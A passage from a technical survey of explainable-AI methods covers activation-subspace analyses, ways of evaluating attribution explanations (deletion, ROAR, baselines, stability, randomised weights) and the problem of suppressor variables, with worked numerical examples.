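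In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification even for language models with random weights. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if the map is restricted, and restricting it to rotations assumes that networks store variables linearly.

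### Finding subspaces without a hypothesis

DAS can find only variables that an analyst has thought of. An alternative is to look for the directions that contribute most to an output. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) start from an attribution method that credits activation $a_i$ with $a_i c_i$, where $c_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to it. They choose the subspace that retains as much of the total credit as possible. Principal component analysis would instead retain as much variance as possible, including variance that has no effect on the later layers.

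*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole activation space without reference to any output. The method starts from the observation that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a". A network can store the values of such a variable in a shared subspace, because only one value occurs at a time.

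Neighbour distance minimisation looks for subspaces of a network's activations that each contain exactly one variable. It searches for the rotation of the activations that minimises the average distance to the nearest neighbour within every subspace. Activations projected onto a subspace with one variable fall into a few tight patterns, so each has a close neighbour, while a subspace that mixes two variables contains many more combinations, so the neighbours are further apart. The method starts with many small subspaces and merges two whenever the statistical dependence between them stays high. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

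Five tests used GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose mechanisms researchers had partly worked out by hand. Each test changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and swapped the subspaces one at a time. A Gini coefficient measured whether the effect was spread evenly over the subspaces (0) or concentrated in one (near 1). The average was 0.71. The best alternative, which clusters the features found by a sparse autoencoder, averaged 0.56, and a random rotation averaged 0.21.

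Most of that lead comes from two versions of the score that divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. Without this division, the averages over the five tests are 0.69 and 0.68, and the clustered features did better on two tests. Huang and Hahn also report the settings that performed best on these same tests, which favours their method.

Their experiment with larger models tested separation more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field of his prize. The model could copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and it followed the text in about 60% of such prompts. One subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, affected only recall. When they replaced its contents with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model always followed the text. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only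 copying. Most other divisions affected both.

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating variables in language models. DAS, which has the advantage of training on the hypothesised variable, performed best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the layer's original neurons.

### Following the parts through later layers

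*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) propagates the inside and outside parts separately through the rest of a language model, without removing or swapping either. This normally fails because the later layers are non-linear. DePass therefore first runs the model as usual and records how much each word attends to every other and how strongly each neuron responds. With these values fixed, the rest of the computation is linear except for how each neuron's response is divided between the parts. The two parts' contributions add up exactly to the output score.

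To divide a neuron's response, DePass calculates the input $a_m$ that the neuron receives from each part $m$ and assigns the share

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}} .$$

The attributions can be wrong even though they add up exactly. In the correlated-inputs example, suppose a neuron reads only $x_1$ and passes it on to the output. For the observation $(1, 2)$, the part that contains $x_1$ gives the neuron an input of 1 and the part that contains $x_2$ gives it 0. The shares are 73% and 27%, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0.27 even though the neuron does not read it. DePass can also miss real effects because it holds attention fixed. If a subspace matters only because it determines where the model attends, DePass does not attribute that effect to it.

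Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each word's language from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The classifier's weights defined a language subspace, and they treated everything outside it as meaning. They asked the model in several languages for a Dutch mathematician's native language and split its activations at layer 15. The meaning part favoured "Dutch" or "Holland" in every language, while the language part favoured common words in the question's language, such as "nicht" and "keine" in German. The language parts also formed a separate cluster for each language, but this is weak evidence for the split because the subspace was chosen to separate languages.

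A second experiment used a direction that distinguishes true from false statements. DePass identified the words in the prompt that contributed most to the "false" side of this direction, and the researchers masked those words. Misinformation in the prompt had reduced the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on factual completions from 58% to 10%. Masking raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method, TACS, which selects words by their own activations. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better in ten of twelve comparisons. TACS did better on the TruthfulQA questions for both Qwen2 models.

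## How projection-based explanations are evaluated

An explanation can predict a model's output well and still identify the wrong inputs, so researchers use several kinds of test, each of which detects only some errors. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python toolkit that collects many of these tests. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists the toolkit's six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localization (whether an image map falls on the right object), complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics.

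### Approximation quality

The share of the output's variance that a surrogate $g$ reproduces is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(X) - g(X)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))} .$$

Relative explanatory power is the counterpart of $R^2$ for KL divergence. A low value of either means that the surrogate is too simple for the model. For example, if $x_1$ is standard normal, the best straight-line fit to $f = x_1^2$ is flat, which suggests that $x_1$ has no effect, but the $R^2$ of 0 shows that the fit is too poor to support that conclusion.

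A high $R^2$ doesn't show that the surrogate uses the right inputs, because a surrogate that uses a strongly correlated input instead can score almost as well. $R^2$ averages the error over cases in which the inputs vary together, so a difference that appears only when they vary separately barely affects it.

A second set of cases can show when a surrogate uses one input as a substitute for another. In the correlated-inputs example, the surrogate $0.8\,x_2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.64 on the original data. If the analyst draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, its $R^2$ falls to $-0.64$, which is worse than a constant guess, while the surrogate $x_1$ still scores 1. However, many of the new cases combine input values in ways that never occur in the data.

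The analogous measure for activations is the variance that a subspace retains. It has the same weakness, because a subspace can retain 99% of a layer's variance and have no effect on the output.

### Tests with a known answer

If researchers know the true component functions $g_k$, they can compute the relative error of each estimate, $\mathbb{E}(\hat g_k - g_k)^2 / \mathrm{Var}(g_k)$. This detects curves with the wrong shape and main effects that contain part of an interaction. The simulations for NObSP and TreeHFD used this test, but the known formula generated the data, and the trained model may have learned a different function. A method that ignores the model and fits the outcomes directly could therefore pass. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the formula into the model by hand.

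The right answer also depends on the definition of a component. For $f = x_1x_2$ with correlation 0.8, the main effect of $x_1$ is $0.49\,(x_1^2 - 1)$ under hierarchical orthogonality and zero under marginal averaging. A method that computes the effect exactly under one definition will fail a test based on the other.

A simpler test measures how much credit goes to an input $j$ that the model doesn't use, for example as the average size of its attribution, $\mathbb{E}|\phi_j(X)|$. Researchers can set up this test for any model by wrapping it in a function that accepts an extra column and discards it, then filling the column with values that correlate with a real input. In the correlated-inputs example, conditional Shapley values give the unused input an attribution of $0.4\,x_2$, which has an average size of 0.32, or 36% of the total credit. An explanation that is zero everywhere passes this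 test, so researchers also have to check that the inputs the model uses receive credit.

Some benchmarks penalise explanations for crediting inputs that the model does use. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses suppressors, which are inputs that help a model although they are unrelated to the target. For example, let $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal to predict and $d$ is independent noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly by using $x_2$ to cancel the noise, but the paper counts any credit to $x_2$ as a false positive.

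For linear models, they build on an earlier remedy that replaces the weights $w$ with $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This gives the covariance of each input with the output, which is zero for the suppressor. But in the correlated-inputs example the same formula gives $(1, 0.8)$, assigning 0.8 to an input that the model doesn't use. Entropic variable projection behaves similarly, with a curve for $x_2$ that is flat in the suppressor example and has a slope of 0.8 in the correlated-inputs example. Methods that measure association with the target therefore do well on a benchmark built around suppressors, but the unused-input test favours methods that measure what the model uses, so no method can satisfy both in general.

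Their experiments used images of 64 by 64 pixels with a known shape hidden in noise. One of the scores was the importance mass error, the share of total attribution that falls outside the shape:

$$\mathrm{IME} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{shape}} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|} ,$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$. Their own method, PatternLocal, usually did best on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes varied in position and rotation and the noise was correlated, two edge-detection filters that never consult the network did as well or better. A low error can therefore come from the image alone.

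Another problem with masks drawn by people is that the model may rely on something nobody marked. The lipstick detector described earlier relied on the area around the eyes, so a correct map of that network would score badly against a mask around the lips.

### Deleting and replacing inputs

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can alter the input and check whether the output changes as the attributions imply. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures of this kind. Infidelity subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the predicted change with the real one:

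$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big] .$$

The other two test a selected set of inputs $R$. With $x^R$ for the input that keeps only $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without $R$,

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}) .$$

A low sufficiency score means that $R$ alone supports the prediction. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on $R$.

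Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. One example is $f = \max(0.6\,x_1,\ x_2x_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with deleted inputs set to zero. Keeping only $x_1$ gives 0.6 and keeping only $x_2$ gives 0, so $x_1$ is the better explanation by sufficiency. Deleting $x_1$ leaves the output at 1 and deleting $x_2$ lowers it to 0.6, so $x_2$ is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because $x_1$ affects the output only when $x_2x_3$ is less than $0.6\,x_1$.

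Finding the $\phi$ with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares projection, like LIME's without the penalty, so a surrogate fitted to the same perturbations as the test has an advantage over other methods. The perturbations can also hide a wrong attribution. If they always change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, then $\phi = (0, 1)$ has zero infidelity for $f = x_1$, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

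### Baselines and unrealistic inputs

For images, the usual tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the pixels back in the same order. Both tests need a baseline, the values used in place of missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed substantially with the baseline.

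Even in linear models, the choice of baseline partly decides which explanation method scores best. Consider $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5, so $x_2$ should rank first. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either input, $x_1$ has three times the effect. Picard and colleagues prove that a zero baseline favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and two perturbation methods, while additive uniform noise favours the plain gradient.

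Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution. The highest-scoring method may simply be the one that restores a recognisable image soonest. None of the common baselines both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer shows no features. This improves the trade-off but makes the test depend on the particular network.

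Deletion tests on tabular data have the same problem, since removing one of two correlated inputs can create unrealistic combinations of values, as marginal averaging does.

### Retraining the model

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images still reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

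The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and records its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop steeply. The ROAR study compared 18 methods on three datasets. This required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the related VarGrad did much better.

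Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one the explanation describes. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This inference can fail when inputs are correlated. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1$ and the model returns $0.8\,x_2$. If $x_2$ is removed, a new model can use $x_1$ and predict the outcome perfectly. Removing $x_1$ instead lowers the explained variance to 64%, so ROAR scores an explanation that wrongly names $x_1$ above the correct one, which names $x_2$.

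Rong, Leemann and colleagues later showed, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. For example, the retrained network can recognise a picture of a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes harder to detect and skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

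The score also depends on whether the deleted pixels form a block. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle, though neither choice used any information about a network. They also blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet in the paper's 2026 version, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

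*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) explains why ROAR rates respected methods below chance. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay. These often lie on the object itself, because they are also evidence for a similar class, and a new network can learn to recognise the object from them. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and delete the rest. They also fine-tune only the network's final step rather than retrain it all, which is about 100 times faster and keeps the test closer to the original model.

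In Cai and colleagues' new test, integrated gradients clearly beat plain gradients on three small datasets. On ImageNet, the margin between deleting unimportant pixels first and deleting important pixels first was 21.5 for integrated gradients with a ResNet-50 but 3.3 with a Swin transformer, which is close to the margin for a random ranking. These results warrant caution because Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds and treat the match as support for their test. The test may also favour integrated gradients because they use the same baseline as the pixel deletion.

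A text model can be prepared for deletion tests in advance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model once on text with randomly masked words, so that the inputs in later tests resemble those it was trained on. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. If the fine-tuned model is also the one in use, the test and the explanation apply to the same model.

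### Agreement between the metrics

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tested the metrics against a known ranking. The researchers took an established explanation, made five worse versions by adding increasing amounts of noise, and checked whether each metric put the six in the right order. They tested plain deletion, ROAR, R-Fidelity, which deletes only a random part of the important pixels, and their own F-Fidelity, which also fine-tunes the network once on randomly masked images. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse.

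| Starting explanation, dataset | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. All four metrics recovered the correct order in these image tests when they deleted the *least* important pixels, which is consistent with Cai and colleagues' argument for keeping the top pixels. This version isn't reliable everywhere, since on boiler sensor data it gave 0.22 for plain deletion, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

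This design shows only whether a metric detects noise. One could add noise to an edge filter's output in the same way, and a metric might rank the versions perfectly even though none of them explains the network.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations* ranked eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets. The rankings differed greatly between architectures, datasets and deletion orders, but agreed across stages of a single network's training. ROAD was no more consistent than simple alternatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and recommends reporting several metrics and their disagreements.

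Similar doubts apply to attributions for internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed the strength of 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and compared the effects with the attributions. With a linear probe, the size of a SHAP attribution correlated with the size of the effect (0.26), but its sign did not predict the effect's direction (−0.05). The probe's weights predicted the direction better (0.41). The correlation for size was lower when the intervention covered all the words instead of only the last one.

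Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not just measurement error. Every metric requires choosing which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response and how to combine the results. The word "faithful" doesn't determine any of these choices, though the metric's purpose can determine some. For example, US lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing a loan, so a metric for these notices should score short lists of reasons. But in the bank procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examined, other choices still had no justification.

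### Stability

A stability test asks how much an explanation changes when something that should hardly matter changes. For a small change in the input, the local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert} ,$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby points. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, uses 10 random neighbours per case. The test can detect noise from random sampling, such as LIME's random copies.

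A constant explanation is perfectly stable, while a correct one may have to change sharply between nearby inputs. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. This jump reflects a real change in which input is smaller, but the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input is 100. Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ at both points, so their ratio is 0.

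One can also redraw the data and repeat the projection. For reweighted data, this shows how much a curve depends on a few extreme cases, which is the problem effective sample size measures. For surrogates, it can reveal interchangeable inputs. If the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs have correlation 0.8, either input alone reproduces 90% of the variance, and small differences between samples determine which one the surrogate uses. This instability is useful information about the data, even if $R^2$ hardly changes.

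The evaluation settings also need to be checked. The Quantus documentation shows that changing only what replaces deleted pixels can alter the ranking of explanation methods.

### Randomised weights

Another test is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, often layer by layer, and measure how similar the explanations are before and after, for example by rank correlation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. An edge filter fails this test because its output depends only on the image.

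Passing the random-network check is weak evidence for an explanation. The MNIST maps from entropic variable projection can't show which pixels an accurate network uses, but they would still pass, because a random network's predictions have little to do with the digits. The check is more informative for activation subspaces. As noted earlier, unrestricted non-linear maps can align an algorithm perfectly even with a random network, which shows that the score comes from the map.

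### Usefulness to people

A controlled study assigns participants at random to see an explanation or not, gives both groups the same task, and compares their average scores:

$$\Delta = \overline{\text{score}}_{\text{with explanation}} - \overline{\text{score}}_{\text{without}} .$$

This can detect explanations that are accurate but too complicated to use. Satisfaction ratings, like those in the ProjEx study, can't replace it. Picard and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead people to find an explanation convincing whether or not it is accurate.

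The result of a user study depends on the task. Suppose participants learn the surrogate $0.8\,x_2$ for the model $f = x_1$. If they have to predict the output for ordinary cases from $x_2$, their mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.36, and the explanation appears useful. But if they are asked how much the output changes when $x_2$ alone rises by 1, they will answer 0.8, while someone who guesses that nothing changes will be right. A study meant to test causal understanding therefore needs questions about changes to single inputs.

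### Which tests apply to which projections

Some tests require an approximation to the model or a score for each case, and not every projection provides these.

| Test | Reweighted data | Surrogates | Decompositions | Activation subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation quality | No, the model stays unchanged | Yes | Yes, if some interactions are left out | Yes, but measure the output as well as the variance |
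| Known components | Only known averages | Yes, within the surrogate's form | Yes, for a stated definition | Only in networks with known internal variables |
| Unused input | Shows association, not error | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an unused direction |
| Deletion or replacement | No, there are no scores for single cases | Yes, for local surrogates | Yes, after adding up each input's share | Yes, by removing or swapping the subspace |
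| Stability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised weights | Yes, but weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A complete decomposition always reproduces the model exactly, so its $R^2$ of 1 does not show whether it assigns effects to the right components. Tests of activation subspaces delete part of an activation and replace it with a baseline value. The results can depend on whether that baseline is zero, the average or the activations from another input. Swapping in activations from another input can also produce a combination that no real input causes, a problem raised in the dispute over dormant pathways.

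## Comparison with gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution

A gradient measures how the output responds when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Perturbation methods replace an input with a baseline or with values from other cases and record the change in the output. Reweighting measures how the output varies with an input across the data, where the other inputs vary too.

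These quantities can differ even for a model with one input. Suppose $x$ is standard normal and the model returns 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 0, but replacing the input with $-1$ lowers the output by 1. Reweighting the data slightly towards larger values raises the average output by about 0.40 per unit increase in the mean of $x$.

With several inputs, correlation adds another difference. For a linear model $f = w^\top x$ whose inputs have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

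$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j, \qquad \phi_j^{\text{marginal}} = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j), \qquad \text{reweighting slope}_j = \frac{(\Sigma w)_j}{\Sigma_{jj}} .$$

The formula for marginal Shapley values comes from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Integrated gradients give the same values if the baseline is the average input. Gradients, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values therefore depend on the input's own weight, while the reweighting slope also includes the weights of correlated inputs.

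### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Stand-in for absent inputs | Runs the model on unrealistic inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | None | No | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | A baseline | Often, between baseline and input | One backward pass per step |
| Marginal Shapley values | Outputs | Values from other cases | Yes | Model runs for many subsets of inputs |
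| Conditional Shapley values | Outputs | Estimated conditional distributions | Not if the estimates are good | An estimate for each subset |
| Reweighting | Stored predictions | None | No | A few passes over the data per input |
| Dependent-input decomposition | Outputs | None | No | A fit that grows quickly with the order of interactions |

A gradient needs no data beyond the case being explained. Integrated gradients typically need tens or hundreds of steps. Reweighting took seconds while LIME and SHAP took hours, but it doesn't explain individual cases, and it needs enough observations near the target mean. The decomposition needs data on combinations of inputs, and these data become sparse as interactions involve more inputs.

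Conditional Shapley values require the most statistical work, with over a million conditional expectations for 20 inputs. For linear models with normal inputs, Chen and colleagues put the part of the calculation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs into matrices that are the same for every case. An analyst computes these matrices once and can then explain each case with a few multiplications. For other models, estimation error is harder to control. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr and xplainfi, two packages for conditional values, don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for these values.

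Methods with access to a network's weights can also trace a prediction backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) contrasts this with SHAP, which treats the network as a black box and measures contributions relative to a baseline. The backward calculation shows a route through the network, which Shapley values and reweighted data cannot do.

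### An ignored input and a suppressor

In the correlated-inputs example, reweighting and conditional expectation credit the ignored input $x_2$ with 0.8 per unit. Conditional Shapley values give it half as much:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\underbrace{0.8\,x_2}_{v(\{2\})} - \underbrace{0}_{v(\varnothing)}\big) + \tfrac12\big(\underbrace{x_1}_{v(\{1,2\})} - \underbrace{x_1}_{v(\{1\})}\big) = 0.4\,x_2 .$$

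If $x_2$ enters before $x_1$, it changes the expected output by 0.8 per unit. If it enters afterwards, it adds nothing, because $x_1$ already determines the output. (At $x_2 = 2$ this gives the attribution of 0.8 from the first section, which matches the reweighting slope only by coincidence.)

The suppressor example from the previous section presents the opposite problem, because $f = x_1 - x_2$ uses $x_2$ only to cancel noise. Suppose $x_1 = s + d$ comes from a microphone that records speech plus engine noise, and $x_2 = d$ from one that records only the engine. If $s$ and $d$ are independent standard normal variables, the methods give $x_2$ the following credit per unit:

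| Method | Ignored input, $f = x_1$ | Suppressor, $f = x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | −1 |
| Dependent-input decomposition | 0 | −1 |
| Moving the cases, ordinary squared distance | 0 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.4 | −0.5, plus 0.25 per unit of $x_1$ |
| Conditional expectation given $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0 |
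| Reweighting | 0.8 | 0 |

Giving more weight to cases with loud engines doesn't change the average output, because engine noise is independent of speech. The decomposition gives $x_2$ the component $-x_2$ because $f$ is already a sum of mean-zero functions of single inputs, and there is only one such sum. Projection methods therefore disagree about $x_2$, since orthogonal projection onto functions of $x_2$ gives zero and the oblique projection gives $-x_2$.

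Activation methods differ in the same way. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are activations, erasing $x_2$ with LEACE removes the noise from both and leaves the output unchanged. Deleting only the second coordinate puts the noise back into the output.

Conditional Shapley values credit $x_2$ in both examples, so they don't identify inputs that the model ignores or inputs that are unrelated to the target. One global measure, an input's total share of the output's variance in the dependent-input decomposition, is zero for $x_2$ in both examples. For the suppressor, the structural part is 100% and the correlative part is −100%. This measure is an exception to the conflict between benchmarks built around suppressors and tests with unused inputs, but an analyst can't tell from a zero share whether the model ignores the input or uses it to cancel noise.

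### Does the model "use" a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that examples like this make the phrase "using a feature" ambiguous. A louder engine changes both recordings but not the output, whereas editing only the second recording does change the output. Gradients and marginal Shapley values measure the effect of that edit, while reweighting shows no change, as with the louder engine.

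Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property, under which a method may assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and SHAP all violate it. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model that corrects for age's effect on blood pressure will give age a non-zero weight, and an auditor checking protected attributes could mistake the correction for age discrimination.

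*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives formulas for a case in which the noise doesn't cancel perfectly. The target is 1 or −1, $x_1$ is the target plus noise, and the suppressor $x_2$ is a second noise signal correlated with the first. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier has weights of 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value. Deleting $x_2$ raises the squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for $x_1$. Shuffling its values raises the error by 0.51, compared with 1.91. An explanation that credits the suppressor would therefore also score well on a deletion test.

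The covariance between $x_2$ and the output is zero, so replacing $w$ with $\Sigma w$ works as a remedy. However, the paper's formula for $x_1$ omits the variance of the target, so it would give this informative input almost no importance when the noise is small. The omission doesn't affect the result for $x_2$.

The association property is too strict when inputs matter only in combination. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither alone predicts $y = x_1x_2$, but together they determine it. The property would forbid giving either input any importance. Reweighting the data to change one input's mean would also produce a flat curve. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that single-input measures miss interactions, but their example doesn't work because it uses inputs of 0 and 1, and each input then predicts the product.

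Nobody knows how often suppressors distort real explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and permutation importance all failed to reject suppressors in a simulation. It expects the effect to vary considerably between fields and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a watermark that predicts nothing by itself and that a model uses only to remove unwanted variation. If an attribution method gave the watermark high importance, the model would appear to be using it as a shortcut. A feature attribution alone can't distinguish between these two uses.

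One possible remedy is to transform the inputs so that they are uncorrelated, which *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests. In the microphone example, the result depends on the transformation. Keeping $x_2$ and replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2$ gives the noise a weight of zero. The symmetric transformation gives the two new variables weights of 0.89 and −0.45, so the weight of the suppressor's counterpart is still half as large in magnitude as the other. Keeping $x_1$ and removing its part from $x_2$ gives the new variables weights of equal size.

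### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the covariance remedy to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate with weights $w$ around the case, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient. It then takes real training cases, gives more weight to those near the case, and computes

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(x,\ w^\top x)}{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(w^\top x) + \lambda},$$

where $\pi$ marks the local weighting and $\lambda$ is a penalty for stability. They use the surrogate's output in this regression instead of the true label, so that the result describes the model and not only the task.

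Their toy problem has $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The optimal model uses $x_3$ to remove the noise from the other inputs. LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all assign importance to $x_3$, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none in their simulation. Over the whole dataset, though, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each as independent of the label as $x_3$. The association property therefore can't explain why PatternLocal should assign importance to them and not to $x_3$.

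The proof that $x_3$ gets exactly zero also has a gap. It uses the covariances of the full dataset, but weighting by distance changes them. In the microphone example, suppose the weights follow a bell curve of width $h$ around the case. Without the penalty, PatternLocal's credit to the suppressor relative to $x_1$ is

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = -\frac{1}{1 + h^2} .$$

For $h = 3$ this is −0.1, but for $h = 1$ it is −0.5, and it approaches −1, the value of the gradient, as the neighbourhood shrinks. An analyst therefore has to use a larger, less local neighbourhood to remove the suppressor.

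The main benchmark, XAI-TRIS, consists of 40,000 images with simple block shapes in either independent or spatially smoothed noise. Smoothing creates suppressors, because background pixels then carry information about the noise on the shape. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in one non-linear task, PatternLocal stayed stable while every other method got worse. However, simple edge filters matched or beat PatternLocal in one of the hardest settings.

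The second benchmark contains 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, which a network has to classify as compact or irregular. The table shows the importance mass error and the earth mover's distance, a Wasserstein distance between the attributions and the true lesions. Lower is better for both. PatternLocal and LIME assigned scores to patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

| Method | Distance, all attributions | Mass error, all attributions | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Mass error, only scores above 0.9 |
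|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all attributions included, PatternLocal hardly improved on LIME, and the gradient methods and the edge filter did better. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look only at the strongest regions, and with a threshold of 0.9 PatternLocal had the smallest distance. Integrated gradients still had a much lower mass error, the measure aimed at false positives, although its results varied widely between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks doesn't fit these figures.

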